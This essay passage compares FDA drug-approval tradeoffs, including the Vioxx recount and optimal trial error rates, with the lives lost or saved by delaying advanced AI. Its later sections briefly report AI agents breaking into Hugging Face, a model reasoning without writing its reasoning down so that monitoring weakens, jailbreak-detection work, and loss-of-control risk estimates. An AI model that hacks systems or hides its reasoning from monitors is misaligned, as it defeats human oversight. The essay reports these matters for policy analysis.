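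So the gain is a sum of money converted into life-years, and nobody observed patients living longer. Between a third and a half of it is company profit. Without that profit, the gain would be 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. The study also considers valuing a life-year at $300,000, which would reduce the full gain, profit included, to 47,000 to 103,000 life-years.

To estimate the harm, Philipson and colleagues looked at the nine drugs that companies submitted under the laws and later withdrew for safety reasons. They counted the 3,252 deaths reported to the FDA and estimated how long each person would otherwise have lived, which gave a total of about 56,000 life-years lost. They called this an "extreme upper bound" because it assumes that none of the nine drugs would have reached patients without the laws and that none of them helped anyone. Even this bound was well below the gain from faster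 review, so the laws seemed to have done much more good than harm.

One of the nine was Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck introduced in 1999 and withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The study attributed 1,349 deaths to it. But the FDA's database contains only reported cases, and the agency warns against using it to estimate how often a drug does harm. For some kinds of drugs, as many as 94% of harmful events go unreported.

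A recount published in 2024 replaced the reports with an epidemiological estimate. Researchers had compared members of a Californian health plan who took Vioxx with members who took other painkillers, then scaled up the difference to all American prescriptions. They estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks. If 44% of these were fatal, Vioxx killed between 38,720 and 61,600 people, at least seven times as many as died in all the accidents on Gieringer's list combined.

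Each Vioxx death meant the loss of about 16.2 years of life. We can recompute the balance using that number and leave the figures for the other eight drugs unchanged.

| | Original count | Recount, low | Recount, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx deaths | 1,349 | 38,720 | 61,600 |
| Life-years lost to Vioxx | 22,000 | 627,000 | 998,000 |
| Life-years lost to the other eight drugs | 34,000 | 34,000 | 34,000 |
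| Total life-years lost | 56,000 | 661,000 | 1,032,000 |
| Life-years gained from faster review | 140,000–310,000 | 140,000–310,000 | 140,000–310,000 |
| Net result | +84,000 to +254,000 | −521,000 to −351,000 | −892,000 to −722,000 |

On these assumptions the balance flips, and by a wide margin. One can question the number of deaths. An FDA official objected that they were not real deaths but the product of a mathematical model, which is true, though it is equally true of the life-years gained. A rough check is to suppose that 94% of Vioxx deaths went unreported. The 1,349 reports would then stand for about 22,000 deaths and 364,000 life-years, which is fewer than in the recount but still more than the highest estimate of the gain. (Deaths probably get reported more often than lesser harms, so this check may overshoot.)

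A more serious doubt is whether the user-fee laws were to blame for Vioxx. In 2008, the conclusion held even under the extreme assumption that they were, but after the recount it depends on that assumption. Nobody knows whether a slower FDA would have rejected Vioxx. The steady share of new drugs withdrawn (about 2–3%) doesn't settle the question, because there were so few withdrawals that a real change could easily have gone undetected.

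Whether the laws did net harm depends on what share of the Vioxx deaths they caused. With the high count of deaths and the low estimate of the gain, they did net harm if they caused more than 11% of the deaths. With the low count and the high estimate, the threshold is 44%. If the laws only brought Vioxx to market a year earlier, and Merck would have withdrawn it on the same date regardless, they caused roughly a fifth of the deaths and could have done either net harm or net good. But if the evidence against Vioxx would also have taken a year longer to build up without the laws, they caused almost none of the deaths.

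The user-fee laws may therefore still have done more good than harm, but no longer by the wide margin estimated in 2008. The result depends on one drug out of several hundred. Vioxx accounts for about 95% of the harm in the recount, and without it the benefits of faster review easily exceed the harm. A study that ended in 1998 would have found hardly any harm. A good record over five or ten years is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the expected harm may come from a kind of disaster that happens once in twenty years.

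### Choosing the rate of error in advance

Regulators cannot wait for the final count before they set a standard. By custom, a drug passes its trial only if the result is so strong that a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of producing it by luck. This is the false-positive rate, and the custom is the same for a cancer that kills nearly everyone as for a condition that most patients survive. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked instead which rate would do patients the least harm, and worked it out for 25 of the most lethal diseases. The working version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), shows the steps:

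1. Put a cost on each error, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Passing a useless drug costs 0.07 per patient, the average severity of the side effects of medical treatment in the United States. Rejecting a drug that works leaves patients with their disease, so it costs whatever the disease costs them, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.
2. Assume that before the trial the drug is as likely to work as not.
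3. Calculate the expected harm per patient for each possible standard. This is ½ × 0.07 × (chance of passing a useless drug) + ½ × (severity of the disease) × (chance of rejecting a drug that works).
4. Add the harm done by the trial itself, which grows with the number of volunteers who take a possibly useless drug and with everybody else's wait for a good one.
5. Choose the standard and the size of trial that make the total smallest.

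The best false-positive rate comes out at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The next table uses the formula in step 3 to calculate the harm, in units equivalent to one death, for trials of the size that the working version recommends. These have 1,027 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer.

| Disease | False-positive rate | Chance of rejecting a drug that works | Expected harm per 1,000 patients |
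|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 2.5% (customary) | 19% | 69 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% (best) | 1.2% | 14 |
| Prostate cancer | 2.5% (customary) | 0.9% | 1.1 |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% (best) | 1.8% | 0.9 |

For pancreatic cancer, the customary standard does about five times as much harm as the best one, because it would reject almost one in five working drugs in a trial of this size. For prostate cancer, the customary standard is too lenient, but this makes little difference.

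In the model, the best standard is looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases, including cirrhosis of the liver (16.6%) and ischaemic heart disease (3.3%). The five exceptions are diabetes, chronic lung disease, chronic kidney disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer, which together make up about three quarters of all the cases. The FDA can therefore be too strict for some patients and too lax for others.

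I would not take the exact percentages too seriously.

The model assumes that an effective drug removes the entire burden of the disease, which few drugs do. If the drug removed only a tenth, the best rate in a trial of the same size would fall from 28% to about 8% for pancreatic cancer, and from 3.3% to below 1% for ischaemic heart disease. Making useless drugs ten times as harmful has the same effect. The case for a looser standard therefore looks strong for the deadliest diseases, but for those of intermediate severity it depends heavily on these assumptions. The harm figure of 0.07 is also an average over ordinary side effects and doesn't separately account for the risk of another drug as harmful as Vioxx.

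### What the FDA changed in 2026

In January 2026 the FDA indicated that it was open to this kind of reasoning. Its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), sets out the agency's thinking but is not binding. A Bayesian analysis combines what researchers knew before the trial (the prior) with the trial's results to calculate the probability that the drug works.

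The customary 2.5% is the chance that a useless drug passes its trial. In *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, Viele (2026) points out that this can be very different from the chance that a drug that has passed is useless. If a trial passes 90% of working drugs and 2.5% of useless ones, and half of all candidates work, about 3% of the drugs that pass are useless. If only one candidate in ten works, the share rises to 20% with the same trial.

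Under the draft, a company can still design a Bayesian trial to meet the 2.5% limit, as most have done so far. It can also propose to count the trial as a success if the drug is probably effective enough, or if its benefits outweigh its risks. The last option may take account of the harm from "not approving an effective drug". Witold (2026) highlights that phrase with approval in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*. The calculation for pancreatic cancer is based on the same principle of counting that harm. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek call the change a major break from the past. They read it as keeping the old limit when the prior contains little information, but dropping that requirement when there is substantial evidence from outside the trial.

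In practice the change may be modest. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) notes that a company can drop the limit only if the FDA agrees. Witold observes that the draft has only one generic paragraph on weighing the two errors, and finds it hard to imagine anyone confidently building a trial on it. Viele asks how the agency will treat rival companies alike, and what happens to an agreement when the reviewer changes. A company might also choose a prior that favors its drug. To counter this, Gelman and colleagues would make every prior public and show how much it affects the result. The draft does let the FDA consider the harm from delay when it agrees to a trial's standard, though it does not give each disease its own error rate.

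### The conditions that make the weighing workable

All of these calculations rely on features of the drug market that are easy to take for granted (whether advanced AI shares them is a separate matter):

1. Regulators make many separate decisions. The user-fee study covered 662 new drugs over 23 years. A standard that is right on average will do well over hundreds of drugs, and a mistake about a painkiller does not spoil the next antibiotic.
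2. The losses have a limit. A drug can harm the people who take it and sometimes their children. Vioxx may have killed 61,600 people, which is terrible, but it left everyone else able to carry on and the FDA able to judge the next drug.
3. People have measured the frequencies. Records show how often companies withdraw drugs and how severe side effects usually are, so the numbers in the formulas are more than guesses.
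4. Someone can take the product back. Six of the nine drugs in the user-fee study left the market within about three years of approval, and the other three within about five.
5. Each mistake teaches something. Labels now warn when nobody has tested a drug in pregnancy, and Gieringer suggests that this may be why there has been no second thalidomide.

Drugs meet these conditions only roughly. Doctors linked deaths to isoproterenol as early as 1964, three years before the first public warnings, and children kept using the inhalers in the meantime. Vioxx stayed on sale the longest of the nine withdrawn drugs, which is surely part of why it killed so many more people than the rest.

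## Counting the lives that a delay of advanced AI would cost

To estimate how many people died because a drug came late, economists multiply the number of lives it saves each year by the length of the delay in years. The same method works for AI. Let D be the number of deaths AI would prevent each year once its medical benefits had fully spread, and let T be the number of years a delay holds those benefits back. The estimated number of deaths from the delay is then D × T. Nearly all the disagreement is about the values of D and T.

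### The area between two curves

A gradual start does not change the total, so we can multiply by the full D even though AI would not prevent that many deaths in its first year. Suppose AI would prevent 1 million deaths in its first year, 2 million in its second, and so on up to a steady 5 million, and that a delay makes all of this happen one year late. AI would then prevent 1 million fewer deaths in each of the first five years, which adds up to 5 million, the full D.

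| Year | Deaths prevented without delay (millions) | Deaths prevented with delay (millions) | Extra deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 and each later year | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The extra deaths add up to 5 million, which is D × T. On a graph, the two columns of prevented deaths form identical curves, one of them a year to the right of the other. The gap between them is T years wide at every height, and it is D high, so its area is D × T whatever the shape of the rise. In symbols, if B(t) is the number of deaths prevented per year at time t, then

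∫ [B(t) − B(t − T)] dt = D × T

A slower rise spreads the same number of deaths over more years. Each of Gieringer's totals for drug lag covers one decade of the same kind of area. In this example, four fifths of the extra deaths come after the delay is over, so a pause could look harmless when it ends.

About 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day. The next table shows how many people would die because of a delay if AI eventually prevented various shares of these deaths.

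| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | D (deaths a year) | Cost of one day | Cost of six weeks | Cost of one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620,000 | 1,700 | 71,000 | 620,000 |
| 5% | 3.1 million | 8,500 | 360,000 | 3.1 million |
| 50% | 31 million | 85,000 | 3.6 million | 31 million |
| 100% | 62 million | 170,000 | 7.1 million | 62 million |

Even the top row, 1% of deaths, is a lot of people. The FDA thought that the heart drug timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year, which scales to roughly 230,000 to 350,000 for today's world population. Preventing 1% of deaths would therefore take two or three drugs that each save as many lives as timolol, available to every patient in the world.

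Moreover, AI would only postpone these deaths. Someone whom AI saves from cancer at 80 may die of a stroke at 88, so that person would lose eight years to the delay. The number of life-years lost would therefore depend on who the patients are and what else would have killed them.

There is one more correction. So far the calculation assumes that medicine stands still until AI arrives, but ordinary research continues during a delay and leaves AI with less to do. Suppose AI makes medical progress s times as fast. A cure that ordinary research would find in P years then takes P/s years if AI starts now. If AI starts T years late, the cure takes T + (P − T)/s years. Subtracting one from the other, the cure arrives later by

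T × (1 − 1/s)

The Atlantic essay recounts that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI could soon compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. That makes s equal to 10, so a one-year delay would hold cures back by nearly 11 months. If AI made progress only one and a half times as fast, the same delay would hold them back by four months, and the losses in the table would shrink by two thirds. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up research much can therefore believe that medicine will one day cure nearly everything and still think that delaying AI would cause fairly few deaths.

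### How many deaths AI might prevent

Amodei, who is among the most optimistic people in this debate, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His 2024 essay suggested that AI might cut cancer deaths by 95%. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so that would prevent about 9.5 million deaths a year, or 15% of all deaths. Preventing 50% of all deaths would take more than three successes of that size.

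The results so far are much more modest. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), an overview from a company that sells AI services to the drug industry, finds that by October 2026 no drug discovered or designed by AI had received full FDA approval. The agency had approved 46 new drugs that year by then, according to its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026).

The AI-designed drug furthest along is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose the protein that the drug should block and another to design the molecule. In a trial with 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 mL more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 mL. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. The large trial that could lead to approval has a target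 of 320 patients and lasts 52 weeks. It enrolled its first patient in September 2026, so full results cannot come before late 2027.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, may reach the market sooner. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a head-to-head trial, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for a rival drug. Its developers started around 2016 with physics-based simulations and aimed at a protein that another company had already shown to be a good target, though many news outlets called the pill AI-designed. Psoriasis rarely kills, so the drug would add almost nothing to D.

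Success rates across trials are more informative than single drugs. Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, phase 2 trials test for signs that it works, and phase 3 trials test it on enough patients to satisfy a regulator. IntuitionLabs cites a 2024 analysis in which 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, compared with 40–65% of drugs in the past. About 40% passed phase 2, which is no better than usual. AI seems to have got better at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but not yet at picking the right biological targets for them.

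If AI-discovered molecules and other molecules both pass phase 3 at the average rate of about 58%, 18–21% of the AI-discovered ones would get through all three phases, compared with 9–15% of the others. The AI-discovered molecules would then be 1.2 to 2.3 times as likely to succeed. That would be a real gain, but the estimate is based on few drugs, since only 67 of the 6,147 in clinical development were AI-discovered.

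Business results have been worse. *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* (Estiri, 2026) cites Recursion and Exscientia, two AI drug companies that merged in 2024 after their value collapsed. Together they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars without producing an approved drug. In *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper asks why nobody can show the results if the whole point of AI is to cure diseases.

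The lack of approvals should lower one's estimate of D less than it may seem. A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so a company that started using an AI system in 2022 would have nothing to sell before the 2030s, however good the system was. The drugs now in trials also come from much weaker AI than Amodei has in mind. The lack of approvals is therefore good evidence that discoveries take a long time to reach patients, but we can learn little from it about what future AI could discover.

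Many of the 62 million also die of diseases that doctors can already cure or prevent, because they are poor or live far from a clinic. A new drug doesn't help a child who dies because she can't get a cheap existing one. AI might help such people by making their countries richer, and Amodei expects much faster economic growth, but this is a longer and less certain route than curing a disease. These deaths are one reason to doubt that D would get anywhere near 100%, even if AI made it possible to cure everything.

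The drugs in trials today would support a D of far less than 1%. Anyone who uses 5% or 50% is relying on AI that does not exist yet.

### Trials, factories and clinics

In an interview in early 2026, Amodei speculated that once AI designs better drugs, clinical trials might take only a year. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, says she thinks this confuses a trial's chance of success with its length. AI may raise the chance of success, which is now about 10% for a drug entering human testing, but doctors would still have to recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them.

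Better predictions of which drugs will work don't alone remove the wait for trial results. Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of older people. Researchers have an unusually good animal model of it, a rat without ovaries, and 84% of phase 3 trials succeed. Yet each trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers must wait for enough of them. That costs $500 million to $1 billion, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Trials of drugs against ageing would need to follow people for decades.

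This limits how much time AI can save. A drug in the middle of the usual range takes 12½ years to reach patients. Companies report that AI has cut early development from four or five years to between 12 and 18 months, according to IntuitionLabs. With that saving, the whole process would still take a little over nine years, and it would take about eight even if early development were instant. The Next Web (2026) also points out that AI cannot turn a five-year trial into a five-month one.

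The FDA's own review is no longer a large part of the delay in drug approval. The agency approved the cancer drug daraxonrasib 40 days after the company applied (BioCentury, *Six first-in-class approvals in August*, 2026), although most drugs do not get such priority. In the 1980s, reviews of important drugs took 8 to 19 months.

Optimists reply that very capable AI would find ways around these obstacles. Millions of AI researchers could look for blood markers that reliably predict strokes, plan every step of manufacture, and perhaps learn to test drugs without human volunteers. Some of this is plausible. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi agree that regulators can sometimes skip a trial of effectiveness, as with near-copies of existing biological drugs, where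 laboratory comparison already answers the question. But they insist on a real trial for an Alzheimer's drug that works in a way nobody has tested in people. Most of the cures that would raise D the most would also work in untested ways.

Teslo also notes that it took 12 years to get bone density accepted as a substitute for counting fractures. Teslo attributes the delay to data spread across many companies, little incentive to pay for the work, and a slow official process, rather than to the science. AI could help with the analysis, but governments and companies would still have to change the rules and share the data.

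These obstacles mostly don't reduce the number of lives lost by delaying AI, although people who favour slowing it often argue that they do. Suppose every drug needs eight years of trials. If AI discovers a drug in 2028, it reaches patients in 2036. If AI discovers the same drug in 2029, it reaches them in 2037, and the people it would have saved in the intervening year still die. As with the slow uptake of timolol, a fixed wait changes when the deaths caused by the delay occur, but not how many there are.

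The obstacles do make a delay less deadly in two other ways. First, they lower s. If medical progress depends mainly on how many trials doctors can run, AI speeds it up less, and ordinary research makes up more of the lost time. Second, they can leave a backlog of drugs waiting for trials. If researchers already have enough promising drugs to fill every available trial for three years, a one-year delay in AI doesn't change what doctors test in those three years, unless the drugs AI would have produced are better than the ones in the queue.

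There is some evidence for a backlog of this kind. Emma Pierson, the computer scientist at high risk of cancer, writes in the Atlantic essay that medicine has yet to make full use of the AI it already has. She mentions AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a Nobel Prize but has not yet transformed drug development. She is probably right that AI is underused, but an underused tool is not the same as a queue of good drugs, and researchers might need better AI to get more out of AlphaFold.

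### Which benefits a delay would postpone

D × T also assumes that a delay postpones all of AI's medical benefits, but that depends on what the policy covers. A common argument for caution is that the dangerous systems are large general-purpose models, while most of the useful medical systems are of other kinds. If so, governments could slow the general-purpose models without delaying the medical systems, and patients would lose little or nothing.

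Rentosertib, which Insilico found with AI systems that do only drug discovery, supports this argument, as does the sepsis alarm that hospitals already use. If specialised tools and existing models would deliver 80% of AI's benefits, a delay that covers only new general models would affect the other 20%, and the estimated loss of life would fall from D × T to 0.2 × D × T.

There are two good replies. First, the largest forecasts of D depend on general models. Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in a decade requires AI that can do a medical researcher's whole job, from thinking of a hypothesis to designing the experiment, and delaying general models would delay that AI. Second, specialised biology models are not obviously safe. A model that designed viruses as fluently as chatbots write English could be among the most dangerous models, so a cautious government might want to slow it down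 too.

The argument therefore works best for someone who expects modest benefits. If AI would prevent 1% of deaths, mostly through specialised tools, then slowing general models would sacrifice very little of that benefit. If it would prevent 50%, exempting specialised tools would not avoid most of the deaths caused by delay, because most of that 50% would come from general models.

### Announced delays and effective delays

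Even with D settled, it would be a mistake to take T from Anthropic's announcement. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend, and it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Claude models already on sale remain available (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026).

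Postponing an Anthropic training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to modelling by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. Lifland (2026), who reports the result in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the postponement, so the later run will presumably start with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

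A waiting period can also delay AI by more than its own length. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development but proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays add up because the wait applies to each new model, but each wait adds less than its full length because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

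Larger delays require stronger measures. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that can be used to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The AI Futures Project would like to put off superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *First look* (2026)). Its forecasters expect that if nobody slows down, AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). If superintelligence followed in 2028, waiting until 2040 would be a delay of 12 years.

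The next table multiplies these effective delays by D, assuming that each policy delays cures as much as it delays dangerous or highly capable AI. For the waiting periods, it uses Lifland's estimates of the delay before AI can do nearly all office work.

| Policy | Effective delay | Deaths if AI would prevent 5% | Deaths if AI would prevent 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement | 2–3 days | 17,000–25,000 | 170,000–250,000 |
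| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | 240,000 | 2.4 million |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | 3.5–5 months | 0.9–1.3 million | 9–13 million |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About 1 year | 3.1 million | 31 million |
| No superintelligence until 2040 | About 12 years | 37 million | 370 million |

If T is two to three days, the total is between 340,000 and 510,000 deaths at the highest possible D, and about 20,000 at a D of 5%. A critic of Anthropic could multiply six weeks by 170,000 deaths a day and accuse the company of causing 7.1 million deaths, but that would use the wrong T as well as the highest possible D.

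But the estimate of two to three days is for dangerous capabilities and may not hold for cures. A cancer researcher who can use only the next Claude model may wait the full six weeks. If a rival company offers an equally good model in the meantime, the researcher does not wait at all, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the big medical advances will come only from AI that automates research in general, they probably depend on the same capabilities that make AI dangerous, and two to three days is a reasonable guess. The effective delay for cures is therefore between zero and six weeks, probably near the low end.

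So a policy has two effective delays, one for benefits and one for dangers, and a good policy makes the first as short as possible compared with the second. The temporary block on biology questions in Anthropic's Fable 5 held back cancer research directly and did little to slow the arrival of more powerful AI. The cap on computing power might do the opposite. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of a company's computing power spent on making its models more capable falls from 64% to 19%, while the share spent on serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The next generation of AI would come later, but hospitals and laboratories could use the present one two or three times as much. The figures in the table are probably too high for a policy like that.

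Amodei himself is a useful test of how the numbers combine. He expects enormous medical benefits, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet he would welcome an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels, because he thinks it could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, two years would cost 62 million lives. He doesn't do this sum in his essay, but his position only makes sense if he thinks the gain in safety is worth even more. (Gould and Bostock calculate that his proposals would not in fact buy a year or two.)

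### A forecast in place of a trial

When economists blame a delay in drug approval for deaths, they usually know a good deal about the drug. Timolol had been tested in a published trial, and Wardell could look at what British patients were already taking. Advanced AI has had no such trial, and no country got it first.

A better comparison is with a drug that has not yet entered human trials. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so it makes sense to multiply the number of lives an untested drug could save by its chance of success. If there is a 10% chance that AI would prevent half of all deaths, and otherwise it would prevent none, the expected D is 5% of deaths, and a one-year delay leads to 3.1 million more deaths on average. If the chance is 1%, the average is 310,000.

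This weakens the claim that delay kills but does not refute it. A sceptic who gives Amodei's forecast only a 1% chance of being right is still accepting an expected loss of hundreds of thousands of lives for each year of effective delay. The sceptic also can't reject the forecast merely because it is a forecast, since the danger that a delay is supposed to reduce is a forecast too.

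## Estimating how much risk a delay removes

A delay of advanced AI can be worth the deaths it causes only if people do something useful with the time. In drug approval, clinical trials delay access to a drug while researchers learn what it does to patients. The time a finished application spends in a queue delays access just as much, but nobody learns anything about the drug. The user-fee laws of the 1990s were appealing largely because they shortened only the queue.

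A delay of AI could resemble either the trial or the queue, but it could also make the AI itself safer. A drug trial can only inform the decision to release the drug, because the molecule doesn't change during the trial. AI developers, however, can alter a model while they study it. As Bostrom points out, safety work can make a system less dangerous as well as show how dangerous it is.

### What people would do with the time

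Amodei argued in September 2026 that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so researchers could have learned little about such behaviour from them. Today's models are capable of it, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Researchers could now use a delay to study this behaviour and try to correct it, much as a drug trial uses time to test for harm. Amodei therefore thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

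Part of this has independent support. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, noted that as superintelligence gets closer, researchers can be more confident that the systems in their experiments resemble it. However, researchers probably solve the easiest problems first, so they may achieve less in later years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that developers who race spend less time at each level of capability, so they have done less safety research by the time they reach the next one.

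Amodei gives no figure for how much risk a delay of a year or two would remove. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up the safety research. Lifland's view does not quite contradict Amodei's September claim. If two years of work cut the risk from 40% to 20%, the reduction would be great, but the remaining risk would still be enormous.

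How much risk a delay removes also depends on how the time is used. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, doubt that people of present-day intelligence can solve the alignment problem, and would use the time to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects the biological versions of that plan to take more than a decade. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, would rather use the time for alignment research on actual AI systems, much of it done by AI. That research requires capable models and a lot of computing power. Under a ban strict enough to stop those experiments, AI would be like a drug waiting in a queue for review instead of being tested in a trial.

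### How fast safety work is advancing

Some safety work has a target and a deadline, so its speed is easy to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding "jailbreaks", ways of getting past the filters that stop people from using its models to make biological or chemical weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders whom the company rewards for finding such weaknesses. The deadline was January 2027, and according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* the company met the goal in October 2026, about three months early. This is real progress in under eight months, but the goal concerned misuse, and meeting it is weak evidence about whether humans could keep control of a superintelligence.

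Research on that harder question has changed direction. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems on which it can measure its progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Teams with plans on that scale could clearly use an extra year. But they would have had less reason to change course if they had expected to understand neural networks fully within a year or two.

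Developers catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, but this safety check is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A slowdown would therefore have some value even if researchers discovered nothing new, because their existing methods would keep working for longer.

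None of this evidence shows how fast the risk is falling, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone can measure that yet. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews about 210 AI safety benchmarks. Only 38% explicitly base their measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and 68% test a single exchange with the model, which is not how people use AI where safety matters most. The benchmarks' designers rarely say whether a better score means a proportionally lower risk. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing data may not show whether AI-automated research is speeding up capabilities more than safety.

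A deeper difficulty is that safety researchers have to show that something very rare will not happen. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that if a model passes 99.9% of its tests, the 0.1% it failed are the informative part. Even a perfect record in 30,000 independent tests shows only, with 95% confidence, that the model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such cases. A popular model has 10,000 conversations very quickly, and the bound applies only to situations like those in the tests.

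This ignorance has a large effect on the arithmetic. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the loss of control over AI as a hazard, a chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. At a hazard of 0.01 a month, the chance of catastrophe within a year is

1 − e^(−12 × 0.01) ≈ 11.3%

Suppose a delay before such a year gives researchers time to lower the hazard. If they halve it, the chance falls to 5.8%, and the delay removes 5.5 percentage points of risk. If they lower it by only 1%, the delay removes 0.1 points, about a fiftieth as much. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research well enough to tell which case is more realistic.

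### Where the probabilities of catastrophe come from

How much risk a delay removes also depends on the starting level of risk. If a year of work removes a tenth of the risk, that is 7.5 percentage points for someone who puts the initial risk at 75%, but only half a point for someone who puts it at 5%.

Estimates of the starting level of risk come from expert surveys, forecasts by individuals and organisations, and arguments. McAleese cites surveys from 2014 and 2016. The forecasters include the philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2020 book, and the AI Futures Project, whose worked example appears in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs that project, gives his own view in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. McAleese argues that a superintelligence with badly chosen goals would probably seize resources that humans need, and that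 it is easier to build a superintelligence than to build a safe one. He thinks the chance of catastrophe might be 90% or more with no alignment work at all. Ord's figure of 10% assumes a serious effort to prevent catastrophe. McAleese therefore settles on 50%, between the two, for a superintelligence launched in 2022 after a little alignment work.

| Source | What the figure is the chance of | Figure |
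|---|---|---|
| Expert survey, 2014 (average) | Existential catastrophe from AI that can do most human jobs | 18% |
| Expert survey, 2016 (median) | An extremely bad outcome from such AI | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI this century | 10% |
| McAleese, 2022 | Existential catastrophe if superintelligence had arrived that year | 50% |
| Kokotajlo | Humans losing control of AI if the present race continues | Over 50% |
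| AI Futures Project | Irreversible loss of control during full-speed development | 75% |

Current opinion varies even more than the table shows. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, while Amodei thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster.

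The figures refer to different events under different conditions, so the spread overstates how much people disagree. A few very worried respondents can also raise an average, like the 18%, without moving a median, like the 5%. The two highest figures in the table come from the same organisation, so they should not count as two independent opinions.

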